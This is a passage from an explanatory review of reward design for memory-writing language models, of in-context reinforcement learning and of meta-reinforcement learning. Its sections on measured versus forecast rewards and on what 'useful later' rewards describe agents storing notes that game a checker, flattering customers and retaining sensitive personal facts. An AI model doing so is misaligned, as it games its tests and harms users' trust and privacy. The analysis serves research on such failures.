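| C | Stores the trip and its date | Stores nothing | Adds the job | "Unknown" | 0 |
| D | Stores the trip without the date | Stores both cities | Adds the job | "Porto, in Portugal" | 0 |

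The mean score is 0, so every attempt's advantage is 0 and none of the twelve decisions changes the model. Yet attempts B and D both recorded the fact needed to answer the question, and D gave a correct answer that failed the exact-match test.

Suppose attempt D had answered "Porto". The scores would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Attempts A, B and C would have an advantage of −0.58 and D would have +1.73. Training would reinforce everything D wrote, including the note that lost the flight date, and make the model less likely to record the date as A and C did. No question asks about the flight, so nothing in this group corrects the mistake. Over many questions such errors tend to cancel out, but each question requires another run through a long conversation.

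Comparing attempts becomes harder as their stores diverge. If attempt D has a better store than attempt C by session 20, D may score higher even if C writes better notes from then on. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) address this in *Memory-R2* by saving copies of the store during a run. They pick some sessions at random, restart several attempts from the same saved copy and compare the results immediately after that session. They also keep a reward for the final store and divide it among the sessions that supplied the evidence for each question. They score answers with F1 instead of exact match, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

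### Hy-Memory's reward for each write

Fei and colleagues train a model to write in three existing memory systems. The model first learns each system's rules from a larger teacher model, then trains with reinforcement learning on windows of up to five chunks of about ten turns each. It makes eight attempts at each window, all starting from copies of the same memory store. The next window starts from the store produced by the attempt with the best total score.

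Three quantities determine the reward for chunk $t$. The recall score tests whether a frozen model can recover the chunk's facts from the store:

$$\text{recall}_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{k=1}^{n_t} z_k$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of questions about the chunk, and each $z_k$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a frozen judge. Most of the questions are about facts worth keeping. The rest are traps about material the model should not have stored, such as a greeting or generic praise, and the model passes a trap only if the store contains none of that material.

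The outcome score measures whether answers to questions that span several chunks used what this chunk contributed:

$$\text{outcome}_t = \frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{q \in Q_t} c_q[t]$$

Here $Q_t$ contains the questions that rely on chunk $t$, and $c_q[t]$ is the judge's estimate of how much of the chunk's evidence the answer recovered. Lastly, a penalty discourages rapid growth of the store:

$$\text{growth}_t = \frac{e^{3x_t}-1}{e^3-1}$$

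The value $x_t$ runs from 0, where growth is free, to 1, where the full penalty applies. The combined score is

$$s_t = \text{recall}_t + 2\,\text{outcome}_t - 0.3\,\text{growth}_t$$

Suppose the model scores 1, 1 and 0.5 on three recall questions and fails one trap. Its recall score is 2.5/4 = 0.625. It scores 1 and 0.5 on two outcome questions, for an average of 0.75. With $x_t = 0.5$, the growth term is about 0.18. The total is 0.625 + 1.5 − 0.055, or about 2.07.

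GRPO then compares the eight attempts on each chunk, so each attempt gets one advantage per chunk instead of one overall. The table shows this for the four attempts in the example, with each session as one chunk and only one recall question per session. Advantages are in brackets.

| Attempt | Flight date | Ana's earlier city | Ana's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (0) |
| B | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (0) |
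| C | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (0) |
| D | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (0) |

Training now encourages A and C to keep the flight date and D to keep both cities. But it still misjudges attempt B, which recorded both cities correctly in session two and then overwrote them in session three. Hy-Memory writes all the chunks in a window before it asks the questions, so the correct write appears to be blamed for the wrong answer, while the overwrite gets an advantage of 0. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution follows evidence and does not prove that a particular write caused an answer.

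On fixed 20% samples of several benchmarks, run in four memory systems, the model averaged 55.49%, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5 and 47.66% for the base model it was trained from. In two of the four systems, its lead over Opus 5 was at most 0.02 points, which the report counts as a tie. In a system not used in training, the lead was 2.86 points. The report includes no ablations, so it is unknown how much of the improvement over the base model came from the attributed rewards and how much from copying the teacher.

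### Process rewards in All-in-One Memory

*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for the steps that lead to an answer. The agent already has the question when it starts writing notes. It searches a record of past events, adds a note or skips what it found, and eventually stops. Its notes therefore serve the present question, while a fixed procedure builds the long-term record.

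A separate reward model scores every step. Its training begins with rules that check how much of the missing evidence a search or note supplied. The researchers then train it to prefer the scores of a reasoning model that has seen the whole attempt. To turn the step scores into one reward, they average within each type of action and then across types:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(\tau)|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}(\tau)} g_c(\bar r_c(\tau))$$

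Here $\mathcal{A}(\tau)$ is the set of action types that appear in attempt $\tau$, $\bar r_c$ is the average score for type $c$, and $g_c$ rescales it to between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent makes three searches scoring 0.9 each, two skips scoring 0.8 each, one note scoring 0.3 and a badly timed stop scoring 0.2. The plain average is 0.69, but the balanced one is 0.55, because the three good searches together now count no more than the one poor note.

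This helps with tied groups, since two attempts that both fail can now get different rewards. Steps within an attempt still share blame, because the training algorithm applies one advantage to all of them. In the example, a good search and a bad decision to stop would be reinforced or discouraged together.

On LoCoMo, the trained agent reached an F1 of 61.0, while the base model scored 55.8. The trained agent's score fell to 57.9 without the rule-based stage of reward training and to 58.8 without the second stage. The base model's score suggests that much of the performance comes from the record of events and the search method.

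### Learning to use files from task reward alone

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes CAMG-RL, a method that gives an agent an ordinary folder of files and rewards it only for completing tasks, with no separate score for what it writes to memory. The tasks involve shopping, software repair, research on a fixed set of documents, and building machine-learning models. They are long enough that the software has to clear the agent's context partway through, but whatever the agent saved in its files remains.

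The training algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier responses, so the agent gets credit for writing a file that helps it finish. In the shopping tasks, for example, one episode contains several sessions. The agent makes six dependent purchases, and the environment clears the transcript between them, so the agent has to save the customer's requirements to follow them later.

After 12,800 training episodes, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 54.4% of test tasks, averaged over the four areas, up from 17.4% before training. A method that trains the model to summarise its context reached 48.0%, and one with six special memory tools reached 25.3%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to pretraining on code, since the untrained model already assigned higher probability to ordinary file commands than to the special tools.

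Two further experiments connect the gain to memory. When the researchers stopped training the model on its memory-writing responses and changed nothing else, success fell to 21.1%. This closely matches the crediting rule in the two-session example, because the reward and the files were the same and only the credit for writing was missing. Erasing the saved files the first time the software cleared the context lowered average success by 14.1 points, and substituting files from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points. These interventions show that later success depended on what the files contained, which a correlation between good notes and good results could not establish.

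The researchers acknowledge that the files last for only one episode and serve only one user. The model learns to leave notes for later stages of the same task, but no training reward depends on how those notes affect the next task.

### Measured use or a forecast

A developer can wait to see whether a note helps, or ask a judge to predict whether it will help when the model writes it. The choice affects the incentivized episode, the period over which consequences can influence the training updates.

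*Mem-T* (2026) measures whether memories are used later. After a successful answer, it finds the memory entries on the search path that led to the answer and credits the operations that created them. It then trains the model to imitate the best-ranked operations. The incentivized episode therefore extends from the write to the question, however many sessions lie between them. A note that is never needed earns no such credit, even if it was sensible to keep. An entry that contains errors can still earn credit by helping with one answer, because the method does not check everything in the entry.

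When a judge forecasts a note's future value, the reward arrives at once and the incentivized episode can end when the note is written. AI safety researchers call this general approach myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training optimizes only the immediate reward, but the judge considers the future when setting it. Like the grader's bonus in the two-session example, the judge's forecast encourages a note whenever it exceeds the 0.1 penalty for writing one. If a terse note would add 0.3 to the next session's reward but the judge valued it at only 0.05, training would make such notes rarer. A polished summary that the judge valued at 0.2 would become more common even if no later session used it.

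Scoring notes by their measured effect on later sessions avoids that mistake, but it reinforces anything that raises the later score, whether or not anybody understands why. If an agent writes "The checker only looks at the first ten cases", the note may help the next session score well while neglecting the other cases. A judge who reads the note before anyone uses it could mark it down, but only if the judge is independent of the results. If developers keep retraining the judge on which notes led to high scores, later results again influence the model's updates through the judge, and the incentivized episode grows longer.

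Most of the systems described here are neither pure measurement nor pure forecast. The validity check in Mem-α tests whether a write suits its part of the memory, which is closer to checking form than predicting use. Hy-Memory measures whether a fact can be recovered, but the choice of which facts deserve a question is a forecast, made by a model that annotates the data. The annotator receives only the current chunk and the facts from the two before it, because its extracted facts became vaguer when Fei and colleagues gave it the whole history. MemBuilder's made-up questions, mentioned earlier, work similarly.

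### Which sessions does the training span?

The conversations in a training run may span months of fictional time, yet the reward for a memory write may depend only on what happens a few turns later. The table compares how long after a write its reward can come.

| System | Source of the reward | How far ahead the reward can lie |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | Exact-match answers | To the questions linked to a conversation turn |
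| Mem-α | Answers, format, size and validity | To the end of a history of up to 30,000 tokens |
| Memory-R2 | Answers and store size | To the end of a conversation of up to 32 sessions |
| Hy-Memory | Recall, outcome and growth | To the end of a window of up to five chunks |
| All-in-One Memory | Scores for each step | To the end of one question |
| CAMG-RL | Task success | To the end of one task, across several contexts |

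Memory-R1 was built for long conversations, but each example used to train its memory manager draws on only a short stretch of one. For each turn, GPT-4o-mini builds a temporary store from the preceding few dozen turns (the paper gives both 24 and 50), and the training example combines this store with the current turn and any questions linked to it. This suggests that the manager gets little practice at preserving an entry through many later updates. Memory-R2 trains over the longest span of the six. It increases the number of sessions in stages, from 8 to 16 to 32, because early mistakes spread through the store and make long runs hard to learn from.

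Hy-Memory passes its memory store from one training window to the next, but it doesn't assign credit across windows. When a bad entry from an earlier window affects the present one, training can't discourage the write that produced it. Developers also need to check that the store persists. Fei and colleagues found that when a fault stopped it from persisting between windows, the software still left files on disk and the run still produced rewards above zero. A developer who looked only at the rewards might have believed that the training spanned many sessions when it did not.

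All six systems train on prepared material rather than live use. In the conversation datasets, the people's words are fixed, so a note can change the answer to a question but not what anyone says next. Similarly, the predictor in the earlier discussion of myopia could not make the word A more common by predicting it. Notes have more influence in CAMG-RL because they affect the agent's later actions, and therefore what it encounters. They would have even more influence in live use, where a note about a customer's mood could change how the assistant replies, what the customer asks and whether the customer comes back.

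### What else can "useful later" reward?

A model rewarded only for getting the right facts into later answers can do well by storing everything. Mem-α, Memory-R2 and Hy-Memory therefore penalise memory size or growth. Hy-Memory also adds traps, because a model could otherwise keep irrelevant material by compressing it. It has only 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks, with at most one per chunk, so at least 85% of chunks have no trap and rely on the growth penalty.

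One type of recall question in Hy-Memory rewards keeping informal details about a person that are likely to remain true. Its traps cover greetings, vague praise and generic text from the assistant, but none of the listed types tests whether the model should have left out a sensitive fact, such as a remark about a friend's illness. Lam and colleagues warn that memory systems can turn sensitive context into long-term storage, and rewarding recall makes this more likely unless developers add a penalty for storing such information.

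Lam and colleagues also describe procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working by repeatedly storing and reusing it. Training that rewards later success could contribute to this if the poor procedure works well enough. For example, an agent that notes "Restart the server whenever a test fails" may finish more tasks than one with no note, so training would strengthen the habit even though finding the fault would be better.

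In live use, a developer might count a note as useful because the customer returned or rated the reply highly. With the same memory store and training algorithm, this measure would favour notes that help the assistant flatter the customer, even if its answers became less accurate.

The published results cover accuracy, store size and task success. As of October 2026, no study appears to have measured these other effects in a model trained to write memories. The file-erasing experiment in CAMG-RL suggests a way to measure them. Researchers could run the same later session with the model's own note, with an empty file and with a plain list of the note's facts, then compare how often the agent flatters the user, reveals personal details or skips a check. If the agent flattered the user more with its own note than with the plain list, the cause would be the note's wording, since the facts would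 be the same.

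## Can a frozen model improve by rereading its own past attempts?

The methods in the previous section all change a model's weights. A frozen model can also do better on its fifth attempt at a task than on its first, if its context contains a record of the earlier attempts. The model makes an attempt, a program or another model scores it, the software adds a record to the context, and the model tries again. Improvement through this cycle is called in-context reinforcement learning. Researchers first used the term for small networks they had trained to improve this way, but it now also covers ordinary language models without that training.

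Frozen models improve by rereading their past attempts when they can retry a task and the scores are reliable. They are much worse at exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value to find out how good they are. Many settle early on an option that looks good enough. In several of the successful experiments, the software around the model did part of the exploring.

### Reflexion

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave language-model agents a way to use their failures without any change of weights. Their system has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, a reflection model that writes an analysis of what went wrong, and a memory buffer that holds these analyses. The evaluator can be a language model, a fixed rule or a comparison with a known answer. The loop runs as follows:

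1. The actor attempts the task with the buffer in its context. The buffer is empty at first.
2. The evaluator $M_e$ scores the record of the attempt, $\tau_t$, which gives $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$.
3. If the evaluator accepts the attempt, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the reflection model reads the attempt, the score and the buffer, and writes a verbal reflection $sr_t$.
5. The software adds $sr_t$ to the buffer, which holds between one and three reflections, and the actor starts again.

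Shinn and colleagues describe the policy as the memory together with the model:

$$\pi_{\theta_t}(a \mid s), \qquad \theta_t = \{M_a,\ \text{mem}_t\}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $M_a$ is the actor and $\text{mem}_t$ is the buffer at attempt $t$. In ordinary training, an update shifts the weights slightly. In Reflexion, $M_a$ stays fixed and an update adds a paragraph to the buffer. The result is the effective policy from the first section, with the buffer as the memory store. Shinn and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient because it gives the actor a direction to move in. Unlike the gradient of expected reward, a reflection doesn't guarantee that a small step in its direction helps. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

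A reflection can help even when its explanation is poor. In one transcript, an agent in a simulated house must examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it took a mug from desk 1, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp, which was on desk 1. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search and recommended finding the lamp before the mug, but it also recorded where the lamp was. On the second attempt, it used that location to go straight to desk 1, where it took the mug first, against its own advice, and switched on the lamp.

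### Reflexion's results in 2023

The table shows Shinn and colleagues' main results with GPT-4 and older models. AlfWorld is a set of household tasks in text form, HotPotQA consists of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

| Test | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion | What told the agent that it had failed |
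|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 tasks | About 75% | 97% | A rule that detects repeated actions or more than 30 actions |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, agent searches Wikipedia | 39% | 51% | Comparison with the correct answer |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, source text supplied | 68% | 80% | Comparison with the correct answer |
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | Tests that the model wrote itself |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | Tests that the model wrote itself |

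The AlfWorld agents had up to 12 attempts at each task, with or without reflections. Those without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. But the software reset the same room for each attempt, so the reflections partly carried over knowledge of that room.

The HotPotQA results depend on feedback that a user would not normally have. The software compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the questions it got wrong. The agent never saw the correct answer, but learning that its answer was wrong gave it information, and on a yes-or-no question this left only one option. The comparison with plain retries is still fair, because agents without reflections received the same retries and solved none of the questions they had first failed. However, it measures success with a checker available, not success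 on a first answer.

The programming results avoid this problem because the model wrote its own tests, so the final answer counts as a single submission. But the results depend on the quality of those tests. On HumanEval in Python, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, but on MBPP the figure was 16.3%. Reflexion stops when the tests pass, so it submitted these wrong programs. Shinn and colleagues say this is why it did worse than plain GPT-4 on MBPP.

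Reflexion did not help in two other tests. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no improvement and wrote no useful reflections. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require a lot of exploration.

### Keeping the attempts and their scores

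Reflexion replaces each failed attempt with a note about it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) instead keep the attempts themselves, each with its numerical reward, and add no written analysis. They call this in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) prompting. Before each new attempt, the software puts as many past attempts into the context as will fit, with the word "Reward" before each score, then adds the task and a short instruction.

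The instruction comes in two versions. In the preset version, the software alternates between asking for an answer different from all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer the record supports. In the autonomous version, the model chooses which kind of answer to give.

Their first test, the Game of 24, shows the difference from Reflexion. The player must make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once. After every step, GPT-4.1 judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 and scores its own work 3 if it is sure they can, 1 if likely and 0 if impossible. The table uses three failed attempts at 4, 9, 10 and 13, which Song and colleagues print as an example of the record. The reflections are hypothetical, and the attempts are held fixed so that only the text carried forward differs.

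| After attempt | ICRL prompting adds to the next context | Reflexion adds to the next context |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 − 4 = 6, reward 3; 13 − 6 = 7, reward 0; 9 × 7 = 63, reward 0; total 3 | "I was left with 7 and 9, which cannot make 24. Check the last pair before choosing it." |
| Two | 10 + 4 = 14, reward 0; 14 + 9 = 23, reward 0; 23 + 13 = 36, reward 0; total 0 | "Adding everything gives 36, which is too much. Subtract at some point." |
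| Three | 9 + 10 = 19, reward 3; 19 − 13 = 6, reward 3; 6 + 4 = 10, reward 0; total 6 | "I had 6 and 4 left and added them. Multiply them next time." |

Before attempt four, a model under ICRL prompting reads all nine steps and their rewards. It has to infer that the third attempt was sound until its last step, and that 6 × 4 would have made 24. A model under Reflexion reads three sentences, the last of which reveals the answer. If that note had instead been "Starting with 19 leads nowhere", it would have steered the model away from a route one step short of success, and the context would no longer include the attempt that could correct it. With plain retries, the model sees no record of earlier attempts, so a fourth attempt could repeat the first.

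The printed example also contains a leak. The task description includes five solved puzzles to show the required format, one of which is 4, 9, 10 and 13, solved as 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). If this puzzle was in the test set, the model had a correct solution in its context from the start. Such overlap could affect at most five of the 100 test puzzles, and every method used the same description, so it cannot explain the large gaps between methods.

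### What the scores achieved

*Reward Is Enough* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The table shows its results on the Game of 24, with GPT-4.1, and on ScienceWorld, a set of 30 simulated science experiments, with GPT-4.1 mini. Both columns count the best attempt so far on each problem. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model write feedback on its own answer and revise it.

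| Method | What carries over | Game of 24 solved | ScienceWorld score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | Written feedback | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | Written reflections | 44% | 74 |
| ICRL prompting, autonomous | Attempts and rewards | 84% | 87 |
| ICRL prompting, preset | Attempts and rewards | 90% | 88 |

The Game of 24 result is more striking because GPT-4.1 scored its own attempts without outside feedback, so the improvement had to come from abilities it already had. Song and colleagues explain this with the common view that judging an answer is easier than producing one. That fits this game well, since checking whether 7 and 9 can make 24 takes a few sums, while finding a way to reach 24 from four numbers takes a search. Song and colleagues expect a model that scores itself to have a lower performance ceiling than one that gets outside feedback.

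The Best-of-N figure shows what plain retries lack. A single attempt succeeded 6% of the time. If every attempt at every puzzle had that chance, 50 attempts would solve

$$1 - 0.94^{50} \approx 95\%$$

of the puzzles. Best-of-N solved 49%, so the chance must vary widely, with many puzzles on which the model fails almost every time it starts afresh. Keeping the failed attempts in view helps on those puzzles by making the next attempt different.

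In a creative writing test, the model had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with one of four given sentences, and it again scored its own work. A separate automatic judge rated the final ICRL answer higher than Reflexion's best in 59% of comparisons, and higher than the best of many independent answers in 94%.

The evidence from mathematics competitions is weaker. Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of the AIME problems with ICRL prompting and 43.3% with Self-Refine, which is consistent with 14 and 13 correct answers out of 30. With the model's longer reasoning mode switched on, Self-Refine led by one problem. On a smaller model, Phi-4, ICRL prompting tied with Reflexion on both competitions, and the judge slightly preferred Self-Refine's writing.

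### Learning across many different questions

In the experiments described so far, the model retries the same problem, so it can improve by remembering facts about that problem. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues gave the model a new question every time. In one of their five tasks, the model reads a bank customer's message and picks the customer's intent from 77 options. The software then tells it only whether the answer is right. This is a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem in which each attempt is a single action and the right action depends on the input.

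The models barely improved when the context kept every past question, answer and verdict. Monea and colleagues fixed this in two ways. Naive+ keeps only the correct answers and makes the model's output more random. Stochastic also keeps only the correct answers, but gives each one a 10% chance of being included in the context for each new question. Because the context changes from question to question, the model explores more varied answers.

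Both methods worked. With Stochastic, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on the bank messages rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. The researchers tested it on 500 messages held out from learning, so it could not have succeeded by remembering answers. Stochastic also had fewer sudden drops in accuracy than the other method. Larger models reached higher accuracy.

Records of failure hurt partly because they contain little information. If a model guesses evenly among 77 intents, a correct guess identifies the intent and supplies $\log_2 77$, or about 6.3 bits of information. A wrong guess rules out one intent and supplies $\log_2(77/76)$, or about 0.02 bits. The record of a wrong guess is just as long, and it pairs a message with the wrong label in a format that a language model tends to imitate. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about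 them explicitly, as Reflexion makes them do.

When the software keeps only correct answers, it does part of the work that the model would otherwise have to do. The context then looks like a set of labelled examples, which language models have long been able to use. But the model has to find each correct answer itself, without labels from a person, so it never gets an example of an intent it hasn't tried.

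### How a model stops exploring

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested exploration in isolation with a multi-armed bandit, a type of problem named after slot machines. In each of 100 rounds, a model presses one of five buttons and reads the results before choosing again. One button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, but the model isn't told which one is better.

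A player who never explores can get stuck on a worse button. Suppose the player presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button pays nothing on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four pays on its first press with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$. If both happen, the best button's average stays at 0 while another button's average stays above 0, so the player never returns to the best one. This happens in 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, of games, and longer runs of bad luck make the total higher.

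Krishnamurthy and colleagues used the term "suffix failure" for cases where a player never pressed the best button in the later rounds. The table shows how often this happened in the last 50 rounds. It also shows how evenly the player spread its presses, from 0 if it ignored some button to 1 if it pressed all five equally. UCB is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried rarely.

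| Player | No press of the best button in the last 50 rounds | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy player, highest average so far | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with results summarised | 60% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with a hint to explore | 70% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, asked for a probability for each button | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

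Each GPT-4 row is based on ten games, so small differences between rows mean little. The broad pattern held in a longer test of 20 games with 500 rounds each, where GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of games. When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures but kept pressing every button about equally instead of using what it had found out. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

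Only the combination in the last row succeeded. It told GPT-4 to balance exploring with exploiting, gave it each button's average and number of presses, and made it reason before answering. Suffix failures occurred in 12% of 40 games when GPT-4 got the raw list of results, compared with 3% when it got the summary. The researchers therefore doubt that this fix would work on harder tasks, where nobody knows in advance which summary to compute.

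Exploring, like writing a note in the two-session example, gives up something now for a benefit later. An agent with a memory store can also fail to explore. The booking website agent's first note was an instruction to run the payment tests one at a time. If a colleague later fixed the interference between the tests, the agent would not find out, because the slow method would still work and the note gives it no reason to try the fast one again.

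### Do newer models still fail?

Newer models are much better at the exploiting half of the problem. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished history of button presses and asked which button had the best record. GPT-4 often chose the wrong button, especially with long histories and close averages, which may partly explain its failures in the full game. GPT-5-mini chose correctly every time.

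The models still struggled with the harder puzzles, in which the best button depends on numbers shown on a screen, and their accuracy fell as the puzzles grew. In a version with text descriptions and irregular rewards, linear regression picked the best action 70% of the time, and every model and aid tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse. Language models were more useful for suggesting a few promising options from a huge range, such as possible titles for a paper. Because the models received a ready-made history, these tests do not show whether GPT-5 models would explore enough to build a good history themselves.

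In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) ran whole games with more recent mid-sized models. The three options were worth 75, 50 and 25 points on average. In the simplest condition the rewards had no random variation, so a model could find the best option by trying each one once. The prompt also summarised the results so far. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 for a model that always picks the best option and 1 for a model that always picks the worst.

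With meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. When the researchers labeled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the setting. In a clothing recommendation setting, OLMo-3.1-32B's regret reached 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option at every turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a lower regret with these labels, 0.17 to 0.27, but it reached 0.56 in the clothing setting when the misleading labels drew on general knowledge.

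A label should lead a sensible player to try that option first, but not stop it from trying the others. These models often didn't try the others, because they treated 25 points as acceptable before they had found anything better. They explored far more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, from which the models learned what scale of reward to expect.

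*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes the same weakness, citing tests from 2025 in which language-model agents explored poorly because they favoured frequently chosen and immediately rewarding actions. *DORA Explorer* (2026) offers a remedy that needs no training, in which a setting outside the model rises during the game to move it from exploring to exploiting. The remedy was tested on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. None of these tests runs the strongest models of 2026 through a whole game, so they don't show whether those models still explore poorly.

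### Separating the reward from everything else

Song and colleagues support the name "reinforcement learning" with what they call a duck test, which holds that a process that looks and behaves like reinforcement learning probably is. They point out that answers improve as the record grows, that the model both explores and exploits, and that performance drops when the record is short or the rewards are missing. But a simple search program that makes random changes to its best answer so far, and keeps the changes that score higher, would pass much of this test, because it also needs a record and a score. So the ablations, in which researchers remove one ingredient at a time, are better evidence than the resemblance to reinforcement learning.

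| Possible cause of the improvement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Independent attempts, best one kept | 49% on the Game of 24, against 90% with attempts and rewards in the context |
| More examples of the task | Past answers kept, rewards removed | Almost no improvement in Monea and colleagues' tasks; lower scores in Song and colleagues' |
| Being told to vary the answer | Instruction to differ from past attempts, no rewards | Clearly worse than with rewards |
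| Any feedback, true or false | "Right" and "wrong" swapped | Almost no improvement in Monea and colleagues' tasks |
| The previous attempt, without a reflection | Last attempt stored for HotPotQA | 8 points below the version with reflections |
| Reflection, without tests to guide it | 50 hard programming problems in Rust | 52%, against 60% for a single attempt and 68% for full Reflexion |

The reward clearly matters. The strongest evidence comes from Monea and colleagues' test with meaningless category names, such as "label1005", which prevented the model from using what it already knew about the words. Llama 3.1's accuracy on a task with 150 categories still rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, but without rewards it did not rise at all. The Rust result is weaker evidence because full Reflexion's 8-point gain on 50 problems is only four problems, about what chance could produce. Still, both the Rust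 and MBPP results suggest that reflection helps only when the model gets a reliable signal of whether it has failed.

Leaked feedback is harder to rule out. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write abstracts from titles alone for 30 papers published after its training data ended. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46, while ICRL prompting reached 0.59 over 200 attempts. They conclude that the model learned from the reward instead of searching its own knowledge.

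That conclusion is sound, but the reward is designed so that each score reveals a little about the hidden text, which adds up to a lot over 200 scores. The measure also ignores surplus words, so a longer abstract can score higher without being more accurate, and Song and colleagues describe no penalty for length. The experiment shows that a frozen model can extract information from a series of numbers, but showing that it became better at writing abstracts would require a test on a new title.

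ScienceWorld's rewards work similarly. In one published example, an agent has to change the state of water. In one attempt, it earned 3 points for going to the bathroom and 66 for focusing on the water there, and it began its next attempt with the same two actions. Switching on the stove had also earned 2 points, but this time the agent tried it before going to the kitchen. The environment rejected the action, the agent did not try again, and it finished with 69 points instead of 71. The rewards showed which actions earned points in this experiment, but the agent would start a different experiment without that information.

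Song and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-32B processes the rewards. They assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to past answers at random and measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its context. Of 2,048 attention components, 29% responded to the reward label, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some attended more to high-reward answers, and a larger number attended more to low-reward ones. The model therefore processes the rewards, but this analysis doesn't show that these components cause the improvement.

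The loop as a whole meets the basic description of reinforcement learning, because rewards change which actions the effective policy favours. How much of this the model does itself varies. In Monea and colleagues' methods, software discards the failures and, in one of them, varies the context. In preset ICRL prompting, software decides when the model should explore. When the model made that decision, it solved 84% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 90% under the preset version, but its instructions described both options and told it to pick one. In the button game, GPT-4 with the basic prompt received no such advice, and it stopped choosing the best button in half of its games.

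## What changes when a model is trained to explore now and profit in later attempts?

GPT-4 often settled on a poor button because it stopped exploring too early, and training on single attempts doesn't reward exploration that only helps later attempts. A developer can instead give the model several attempts at the same task, carry the record of each attempt into the next, and train the weights on the reward from the whole series. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. Training changes the weights slowly, over thousands of tasks, but within one task the model adapts quickly by reading what happened in its earlier attempts. It can still do this after the developer freezes the weights.

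Papers in this field usually call one attempt an episode and the linked series a trial. "Attempt" and "chain" are clearer when a text also discusses the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences affect the training updates.

### Reward for one attempt and for a chain

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give both objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of one attempt:

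$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\,r_t\Big]$$

Their version of meta-reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of a chain of $N$ attempts:

$$J_{\text{chain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,g_1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}\,g_2+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,g_3+\dots+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{N-1}\,g_N\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an attempt, and $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ discounts rewards within the attempt. $g_n$ is the discounted total for attempt $n$, computed as in the first formula, and the new factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ discounts rewards from later attempts. Under the second objective, an action in attempt one gets credit for rewards from the rest of attempt one plus the discounted rewards of attempts two and three.

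Neither formula contains a bonus for trying new things. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the need to explore as implicit, because a model that quickly finds out how a task works earns more reward in its remaining attempts.

### A bandit with three attempts

Suppose each attempt is one press of a button, and a chain has three attempts. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.6. The other button is new in every chain. With probability 0.4 it gives 1 on every press, and otherwise it always gives 0. Testing it gives 0.4 on average, 0.2 less than the safe button. But one press reveals which kind it is, and a player who remembers the result can choose the better button in later attempts, averaging 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 per attempt.

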